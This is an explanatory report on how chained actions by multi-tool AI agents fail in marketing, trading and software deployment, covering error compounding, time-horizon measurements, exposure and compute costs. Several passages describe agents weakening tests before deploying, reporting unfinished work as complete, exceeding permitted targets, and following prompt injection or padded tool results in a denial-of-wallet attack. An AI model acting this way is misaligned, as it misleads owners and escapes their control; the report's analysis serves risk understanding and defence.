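# Multi-tool AI agents in marketing, financial trading and software deployment: how chained actions fail

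## What a multi-tool agent is and what work it is given

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task and replies with a request for an action, such as a web search, a purchase or a command on a server. The software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next request. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, whereas an agent with the right tools can publish a web page, place a trade or change a program while customers are using it.

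Companies and private users now give multi-tool agents work in marketing, financial trading and software deployment. In all three fields, an agent can use far more computing than its task justifies, trigger its own next step in an endless loop, access data that nobody meant it to reach, or run code that nobody has checked.

### The loop

Two pieces of software take part. The *model* takes in text and produces text. The *host* is an ordinary program that sends the model its text, carries out what the model requests and passes back the results. One execution of an agent, from receiving a task to stopping, is a *run*. It goes like this:

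1. The host sends the model the task and a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies. If the next step needs an action, the reply contains a *tool call*: a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The host reads the request, performs the operation and collects the output.
4. The host sends the model everything so far, which now includes the model's own request and the result.
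5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call or the host cuts the run off.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model chooses which tool to use, what inputs to give it, and when to stop. The host, or a system it contacts, carries out every action that has effects outside the conversation.

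The developer does not always run the whole host. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a single request from the developer's program may set off several searches before anything comes back. The developer then usually reads the results afterward and cannot inspect each step before it happens.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building kit, gives a small example. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file of a program. The model first asks the host to run the tests, and three fail. It then asks to read the file and its tests. In the third round, it edits the file and has the host run the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports success in plain text and contains no tool call, so the host ends the run. No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. The model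 used the test output to decide which files to read, then used their contents to decide on the edit. These are *chained actions*, meaning tool calls in which later ones depend on the results or side effects of earlier ones. A bigger job can involve dozens of them.

In that example, the run ended because the model stopped requesting tools. The host can also end a run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual limits: a maximum number of turns, a timeout, a cap on retries and a budget. In Anthropic's kit, the caps on turns and spending are off unless the developer sets them.

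The host can also check a request before executing it. A developer can set it to approve some tools automatically, block others, or ask a person each time. When the host blocks a call, the run continues. According to Anthropic, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A developer who wants a blocked call to end the run has to build that in.

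### Context, credentials and the rest of the vocabulary

The text the model receives in each call is its *context*. It contains the task, the tool descriptions, the model's earlier replies and all the results so far, so it grows with every step. Providers measure and bill for it in *tokens*, which are small pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Opening a large file can add thousands of tokens, which stay in the context for later steps.

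When a run nears the context's maximum size, Anthropic's kit replaces the older messages with a summary, and the company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In chained work, if a user writes "never spend more than $500" only in the opening message, the summary may omit that limit. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a separate file that the host includes with every request.

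Developers can keep the main agent's context small by having it start *sub-agents*, other agents that each do part of a job. In Anthropic's kit, a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation and does not see the main agent's exchanges. It returns only its final answer, so the main agent acts on a summary without seeing the details of the work.

A *credential* is a key, password or similar secret that lets its holder use a system. The host holds the credentials, so when the model requests a purchase, the host attaches the account key and sends the order, and the model sees only the tool's description and the result. This keeps the key from the model but does little to limit what the model can do, because the host will carry out any operation the key permits unless it checks the request first. The key can still reach the model if one of the tools runs arbitrary commands on a computer where someone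 has stored the key in a file, because a command can print the file into the model's context. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security-response business, recommends isolating credentials on developers' machines so that software add-ons cannot read the raw keys.

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment, such as a virtual machine, where a program can run without affecting anything important outside it. If a coding agent deletes every file it sees in a sandbox, only copies are lost. The sandbox doesn't protect anything the agent can reach through an outside connection, and useful agents usually need a few such connections.

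*Prompt injection* happens when an agent reads a web page or other material and the model follows text in it as if it were an instruction. This is possible because the user's task and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text in the same context, and nothing reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read. Criminals already use prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants. Mandiant attributes this to a group it calls UNC6780, which was behind a wave of attacks on shared software components that the firm dealt with in March 2026.

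### One ordinary chain in each line of work

In marketing, a small company might ask its agent to promote a new running shoe. The agent searches for what competitors charge and what their buyers complain about, then drafts a page from the findings. It publishes the page through the company's website software, which returns the address. The agent puts that address in an advertisement and sets a daily budget on an advertising platform. The next day it reads the click figures and shifts money to the version that did better. The host needs credentials for the website and the advertising account, and the advertising credentials let it spend money.

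A trading agent might begin by reading the morning's headlines and prices. It compares them with its owner's strategy and current holdings, decides to buy, and sends an order to the broker. The broker may reply that only part of the order went through. The agent then has to reconcile, which means comparing the holdings the broker reports with those it expected and ordering only the difference. An agent that skips this step, or mistakes a slow reply for a failed order, can buy the same shares twice.

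In software, the chain starts with a bug report. The agent reads it, finds the relevant code, edits it and runs the tests. If they pass, it deploys the change by moving the new code into *production*, the live system and data that customers depend on. Deployment is the one step added here to the example from Anthropic's documentation, and it needs a much more powerful credential than the other steps. The passing tests also become the main evidence that the change is safe to release, whether or not anyone designed them for that purpose.

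In all three chains, the agent begins by reading and ends by taking an action that other people will notice. It often reads text written by strangers, such as competitors' pages, news and bug reports that anyone can file. The American broker Robinhood is offering its customers' trading agents several data feeds, one of which tracks online chatter about thousands of stocks, so those posts can influence what an agent buys.

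### From AutoGPT to the agents of 2026

Public enthusiasm for using language models this way grew quickly in the spring of 2023. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a small games and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March. The open-source program ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. Marketing was among the first proposed uses. In April, Fortune (2023) described how a similar program, BabyAGI, could plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or set up and run a content marketing business.

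AutoGPT, one of the first popular agents, normally asked its user to authorise each action, but its "continuous mode" ran without asking. In both the user guide and the early readme, the developers warned that this mode is "potentially dangerous" and may cause the AI to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users could limit the number of continuous steps or stop the program from the keyboard. By default, the agent can read and write files only in its own folder, and the guide advises against lifting that restriction outside a sandbox. The developers had already recognised two of the failures that concern users today, and had adopted some of the remedies used now.

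Three and a half years later, the unattended loop is a commercial product. According to Mandiant, companies mostly used AI to look things up in 2025, and in 2026 they deployed agents that call other systems and adjust production settings.

Agents are used much more in software than in the other two fields. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified almost a million tool calls made through the company's public interface, and nearly half were for software engineering. This somewhat overstates software's share of agents, since coding involves many calls per job. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing and reviewing code, a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it is called a pull request. GitHub reports that more than 40% of its pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September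 GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the September count as 110 million, about six times the March figure.

These figures are about writing code, though, and drafted code still has to be deployed to production. GitHub's percentages don't measure how many agents hold the credential to deploy it. Some clearly do, since Anthropic's classification found a distinct group of calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications.

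In trading, the clearest numbers come from Robinhood. In May 2026 the company let customers connect their own agents to its platform, and Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 had opened accounts for this purpose by late September. It then announced agents built into its app, which need no technical setup. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put their potential audience at roughly 29 million customers. Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as "transacting", but checking a share price also counts as using a tool, so the number of trades must be smaller, perhaps by a lot.

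The money involved is still modest. On Robinhood's October earnings call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agent accounts held over $250 million. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion Robinhood holds for its customers, and the average agent account holds under $2,000 if the September count of agent accounts is still about right. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has also let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from users' accounts since June, within limits the user sets. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to the major assistants too.

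Marketing's share is harder to estimate. The nearest categories in Anthropic's study are sales and e-commerce, and each made up no more than a few percent of tool calls. The study covers only one provider's traffic, from a period that ended early in 2026, so it would miss marketing agents that run on another company's model. The data support little more than the conclusion that marketing agents were a small part of the total at the start of that year.

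The best measurements of how long agents work unattended cover coding. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell slightly, which Anthropic attributes partly to a rush of new users. These measurements predate the models that most agents now use, and the long runs have probably become longer.

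People also watch less closely as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code proceed without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Across Anthropic's public interface, some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified these calls itself, and customers may have people check the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

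An agent can also work unattended by running repeatedly on a schedule, which timing single runs does not capture. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops that will let customers have an agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight. Each run might take a minute, but the schedule might continue for months. By default, the customer has to approve every trade, but can turn that requirement off.

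## Why chaining actions raises both capability and risk

An agent whose only tool is web search returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. The same model can run a campaign if it also has a publishing tool and an advertising account. It is no better at any single step, but it can do more because each action builds on the one before. For the same reason, a small mistake can affect many later actions before anyone notices.

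Chained actions are linked by their results and their side effects, and the side effects are easier to overlook. If an agent deletes a folder, every later command runs on the changed disk, whether or not the model read the output of the deletion. A large number of calls is not a chain unless later calls depend on earlier ones. When an agent looks up fifty share prices and gets one wrong, the other forty-nine are still right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, treats task length the same way. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because many people could easily share the work.

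The argument that chains raise risk along with capability has four premises:

1. Added tools allow sequences of actions that no single tool allows.
2. An error in one step becomes the input of the next.
3. Permissions that are harmless apart can be harmful together.
4. The chain may reach an irreversible action, one that nobody can undo except at a large cost, before a person looks.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of tools. Three tools allow 243 sequences of five calls, and ten tools allow 100,000. Nearly all of these are useless, but a few complete a whole job, like the shoe campaign that runs from a web search to a paid advertisement. Because the model picks the sequence as it goes, nobody has reviewed it in advance.

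Errors pass along the chain because the model can work only from what the host sends back. An engineering post from the software company Red Hat gives an example. Models format their tool calls in slightly different ways, so the host needs a parser, a piece of code that extracts the tool call from the model's reply. If the parser looks for inputs under the label "arguments" and the model wrote "parameters", the tool may run with empty or wrong values. This doesn't cause a crash, and the agent plans its next step as if the call had worked. If one reply contains three tool calls, a mismatched parser may pass on only the first. A trading agent could then plan around cash from a sale that never took place. Red Hat gives no figures for how often these errors happen, but switching to a different model can be enough to cause them.

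People usually grant permissions one tool at a time, but tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a coding agent may edit a program's tests and may also deploy any change that passes them. Each permission seems reasonable alone, because editing a test doesn't alter what customers use and only tested code is deployed. But an agent with both permissions can weaken a test that its change fails, then deploy the change. Likewise, an agent that can post on social media and buy shares could talk up a stock it has just bought. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and some risks only appear with three. One well-known route to data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and an outgoing channel. These examples show that harmful combinations exist, but not how often an agent will stumble into one.

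Speed makes it harder for a person to step in before an agent does something irreversible. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a manager who checks on an agent as often as on a human employee will find much more already done. Recovery that people were relying on can also turn out to be impossible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the recovery data. A backup doesn't make a deletion reversible if the same credential can delete the backup too. Jarmak adds that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

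### How small errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. An agent completes a 20-step chain 82% of the time if it is 99% accurate per step, but only 36% of the time if it is 95% accurate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how long a chain can be at a required success rate s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p), which gives these lengths:

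| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% | Length at which success falls to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it lets an agent complete chains ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests therefore hide a lot of progress. At 99.9% accuracy, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a chain of nearly 700 steps, but for a 99% chance of success, the chain can be no longer than ten steps.

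The main objection is that real steps aren't independent and real agents repair their errors. Sinha and colleagues themselves offer the formula only as an illustration. A coding agent that breaks something often sees a failing test and fixes it two steps later. If the agent or the host catches and repairs a share r of errors, the failure rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps is

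[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n.

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.8, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the agent's chance of completing 20 steps rises from 82% to 96%, even though it is no more accurate at the first attempt.

The correction is right, but r isn't the same for every step, because an error has to be repaired before it does harm. If the last of the same 20 steps is an irreversible payment, only errors in the first 19 can be repaired, and overall success is about 95%. The payment step then causes about a fifth of all failures, and any uncaught error from an earlier step also carries through to the payment.

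If only the agent checks its own work, r can't be high either. An agent that has misunderstood a bug report will probably write a test that repeats the misunderstanding. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 coding tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every one of its trials, but an external check found that it had resolved the task in only 44% of them. A host that took submission as proof of success would have passed all the failures on to the next step.

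### Does accuracy per step hold steady?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model that fails has failed to carry out a known procedure.

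All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its trials. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model did much better than that on its first step, so its accuracy was falling as the chain went on.

To see why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Larger models coped better with length, but they were still more likely to go wrong after seeing their own mistakes. Because one error makes the next more likely, assuming that errors are independent overstates how reliable these models are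 over a long chain.

The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also allowed far longer chains. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn and required 80% success, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result is about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and current ones are stronger. But adding numbers is much easier than running a business, because there are no tools to choose between and no outside world that changes in response. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for real work. Their scoring also gives no credit for mistakes that a model later corrects, so it measures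 p but not r.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a different problem in reasoning models. They can make more errors in the early steps of a chain simply because the chain is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, 100 arithmetic problems in which each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. The model attempted each problem eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when more steps followed. Based on the short-task result, p^n gives a 76% chance of completing all 48 steps correctly, but only 72% of the long runs were still correct at the halfway point.

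The effect went in the same direction on three further sets of problems. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. An agent's context also grows as it works, which raises the token bill. But both of Zhao's models are small, and the task used no tools. Larger models handled long histories better in Sinha's experiment, so the loss in a leading agent is probably smaller. The result is still a good reason to distrust a reliability figure for a long job that was extrapolated from short ones.

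### How success falls on realistic tasks

METR measures the decline on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and uses the time they need as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, and METR fits a curve to the success rates. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may finish them in a fraction of that time.

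In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that the compounding formula explains this curve, with minutes of human work in place of steps. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

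The fit was only rough evidence for the mechanism. Ord noted that METR's tasks were all automatically scorable and involved no other agents. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

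In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. The new evidence came from Hamilton (2026), who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and the effect is stronger for humans. That would support the objection about repair.

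Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% failure rate at every step and the other half have a 20% rate. The average failure rate at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most runs of the hard tasks have failed, and the average rate among the surviving runs is 3%. The rate seems to fall although it never changed within any task. METR's curve also mixes easy and hard tasks, so a falling average is compatible with a falling, constant or rising rate within each task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

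Running the same task several times gives some of the missing information. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So a large part of an agent's failure rate comes from particular tasks that it can't do, and bad luck at each step explains less of it than p^n suggests. This helps a company that can test a task first, because a consistent failure will probably show up in the first trial.

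Tasks with mixed results are more troublesome because an agent can pass a trial and fail the following week. In an analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of its runs. It was about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run. Zhao's model predicts that it would be four times shorter if the failure rate within each task were constant. The smaller ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, contrary to Hamilton's result. But this inference assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own, which was not true in Zhao's experiments. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less error-prone partway through a task.

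The right measure of success over repeated runs depends on the job, as Jarmak also advises. If each run independently succeeds 70% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, but only a 24% chance that all four do. The first figure matters to a programmer who can pick the best of four drafts, while the second matters to the owner of a trading agent that has to work every morning.

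### The latest horizons and the reliability they leave out

METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can finish have grown so fast that it has needed longer tasks to measure them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. By May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand, but the growth is not in much doubt. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,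 2026) tried other ways of treating the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A week-long horizon at 50% is a poor guide to how an agent will do on work that has to succeed almost every time. For a 40-hour week, Ord's constant-rate model puts the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, which Ord now considers typical of agents, puts it at about two minutes. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, yet Ord's comparison puts the 99% horizon 20 times longer on METR's curve than on the Weibull. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken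 tasks could distort the result. Even 99% is a modest standard for an agent that places orders or deploys code, because at 20 runs a day it allows a failure every five days on average.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and a success test that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives an example from the November update, in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

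Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous, comparing METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from other benchmark scores, so this isn't a direct comparison with METR's measurements, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. Even if the true gap is a good deal smaller, a model's success on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a marketing agent built on a similar model can complete a week of campaign work unaided.

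### Why a better agent can cause more failures

Exposure, the expected loss over a period, is the number of runs times the chance of a harmful failure per run times the loss per failure. A more reliable agent fails less often per step, but its owner may respond by giving it more runs, longer chains and access to more money.

An agent with a 0.5% chance of an uncaught failure at each step will fail just under 5% of ten-step tasks, so if it does 100 of them, about 5 will fail. Suppose its successor is ten times more reliable, with a 0.05% failure rate per step, and the owner therefore gives it 1,000 tasks of fifty steps each. About 2.5% of those will fail, or about 25 tasks. The new agent may still be well worth having, because it finishes about 975 tasks instead of 95, but someone has to deal with five times as many failures.

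When failure rates are low, the expected number of failures is roughly the total number of steps times the failure rate per step. In the example, the number of steps rose fiftyfold, from 1,000 to 50,000, while the failure rate fell tenfold. Exposure rises when total steps times the loss per failure grows faster than reliability improves, which need not happen. If the owner had kept to the original 100 ten-step tasks, the better agent would have failed about once every two batches. A spending limit can also keep the loss per failure from growing. If the agent takes over work from people or older software that failed more often, total losses across the business can fall even while the agent's own failures increase.

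Some evidence suggests that the use of agents in software has been growing faster than their reliability. Judging by GitHub's figures, the number of pull requests drafted by agents rose at least sixfold between March and September 2026. METR's horizon, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, would have grown about threefold in the same period. Under Ord's constant-rate model, the failure rate per minute of human work would then have fallen to about a third, so use grew at least twice as fast as reliability. The comparison is crude, because people review many pull requests before the code goes live and a failed METR task harms nobody. But it suggests that exposure can rise even while agents are improving very fast.

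Some safety improvements outweigh a large increase in use. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. An owner could therefore give the newer model far more work and still expect fewer violations of this one kind. How much more work depends on how many cases were tested. A model that passes 300 trials without a violation could still have a true rate of nearly 1%, or about ten violations in 1,000 tasks.

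## Excessive compute use

Compute use is excessive when it costs more than the task is worth or exceeds what the owner authorised. It includes tokens and any machines the agent rents. An agent that spends $40 on tokens for a product page that earns $10 has overspent, even if its owner set no limit. An agent that finishes a valuable job by charging an account nobody told it to use has also overspent.

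A task can be worth surprisingly little. An agent that spent $5 on research tokens every trading day would cost about $1,250 a year. With the average Robinhood agent account, it would have to earn a return of over 60% a year just to cover that cost.

Some owners want to spend heavily, so a large bill isn't proof of a failure. The value of the work that agents do for OpenAI's researchers, measured at the company's pay-per-token prices, has recently doubled about once a month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running several agents at once is also common. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

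Ordinary coding jobs are cheap. Dolezal (2026) gave two agents the same 49 changes to make to an open-source project, as reported in *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*. The estimated cost was $44.00 for Claude Code and $27.29 for Codex, or about 90 and 56 cents per change. The difference came entirely from the larger changes, because each agent chose its own route through the code and how much checking to do. An owner therefore can't look up what a task should have cost, and a bill twice the usual size may only mean that the agent checked its work more carefully.

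Overuse also differs from an infinite loop. A run can make progress at every step and finish, yet still waste a great deal of money. A loop doesn't end on its own, but it may cost very little if each round is small. Theft of model access, where a stranger steals a key and runs their own jobs with it, is a separate problem. In excessive compute use, the owner's own agent does the spending, though a stranger may have provoked it.

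### Rereading a growing context

Because the host resends the whole context at every call, the provider charges for the old results again each time. Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, and the nth reads P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls, the total input is

N·P + [N(N − 1)/2]·T.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula, which leaves out the model's replies, so real totals are somewhat higher.

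With a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and results of 2,000 tokens each, an agent reads 2.7 million tokens over 50 calls and 10.4 million over 100, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the input. From the seventh call onward, rereading old results accounts for more than half of the running total. One careless step early in a run can add many tokens because every later call rereads its result. If the fifth of 100 calls opens a 50,000-token file, the model reads that file 95 times, which adds 4.75 million tokens.

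With *prompt caching*, the provider stores its processed version of the start of the context and charges less to reuse it as long as that text is unchanged. The host can also reduce the cost by compressing older results into summaries long before the context is full. The table shows both effects in the same example. It assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that compression cuts each result to 200 tokens once the model has read it.

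| Calls | Input with all results kept | Full-price equivalent with caching | Input with older results compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.14 million | 0.03 million | 0.08 million |
| 50 | 2.7 million | 0.36 million | 0.58 million |
| 100 | 10.4 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 200 | 40.8 million | 4.4 million | 5.3 million |

Caching cuts the cost of the long runs by almost 90%, but going from 50 calls to 100 still more than triples the bill. The discount also depends on how soon the agent makes its next call. *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI guarantees to keep cached text for at least 30 minutes with its GPT-5.6 models, so an agent that checks on a slow job once an hour may pay full price for its whole context at every check.

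Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of keeping raw history by running two models on 12 short tasks, each with the full history, with older results compressed and with older results deleted. Keeping the full history cost 21 to 36% more than compressing or deleting, even after caching discounts. But deletion made the models fail tasks that needed the earlier results. Each model solved only 2 of the 12 tasks with deletion, compared with 10 and 11 with compression. The tasks had just three tool steps, so the saving was only about a hundredth of a cent per task. The formula implies a larger percentage saving on longer runs, provided the summaries keep what the agent needs.

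Agents can waste a lot of compute while waiting. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines an archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. In 52 sessions, Codex was in "goal mode", which restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn until it reaches the goal. Those 52 sessions, about 1.4% of the total, used half of all input tokens. When an agent in this mode had to wait for something, it kept checking, and it could reread hundreds of thousands of tokens each time only to find that nothing had changed.

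### Sub-agents, rented machines and dearer models

By the same formula, sub-agents can save money. Ten sub-agents making 10 calls each read 1.4 million tokens in total, compared with 10.4 million for one agent making 100 calls. This works only if they divide the job cleanly and then stop. If each has to read the same large program first, the owner pays for that reading ten times, and sub-agents that stay active build up long contexts too.

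The developer rulestack reports in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* that one prompt to a Claude Code agent ran for 23 hours and used 3.57 billion tokens. Twenty-two long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion of those tokens, an average of over 100 million each.

Some models now start sub-agents without a separate instruction, as GPT-5.6 does on its "ultra" setting. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one subscription covers 75 to 400 standard tasks in a five-hour window but only 5 to 10 ultra tasks, so an ultra task uses roughly 15 to 40 times as much of the allowance. OpenAI says the model has a strong sense of when to start sub-agents, but also suggests giving it instructions on when to start them so that it uses the extra tokens only where they would improve the result.

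An agent with a cloud credential can also spend money on servers. A single tool call can rent a server that is billed by the hour until someone shuts it down, so charges can continue after the run has ended. The token count doesn't include these charges, so a host that limits only tokens would not stop an agent from renting a hundred servers with a short request.

The price of each token can also change during a job. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, costs roughly twice as much per input token as the middle one and five times as much as the cheapest. If the host lets an agent choose the model for its sub-agents, the agent can raise the cost of the job. A new model can also cost more to run at the same listed price if it uses more tokens. Schmalbach, a software developer, found that sessions used 2.25 times as many tokens after the top model changed from GPT-5.5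 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI listed the same input and output prices for both. The later sessions may have involved harder work, which could explain some of the increase.

The agent may also switch from a flat-rate subscription to an API key billed per token. The owner then starts paying for usage that the subscription had seemed to cover, even though the model and the work can stay the same.

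### When a tool's results inflate the bill

In a *denial-of-wallet* attack, an outsider can run up a victim's costs without stealing a key, by making the victim's own system use up paid resources. Zhang and colleagues studied a version aimed at agents, in which the attacker gains control of what an outside service returns. The owner has already connected this service, which might be a document search, and the host adds its results to the context. The results look plausible, but they are bulky or lead the agent to keep asking for more.

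The researchers first checked that the extra text is counted again in every later call. GPT-5.5 had to retrieve a three-page document, and they added about 400 useless tokens to the first result. Each of the three later calls was then 404 to 407 tokens longer than in an ordinary run. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens over the three calls, as the formula predicts. The agent completed the task every time, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared.

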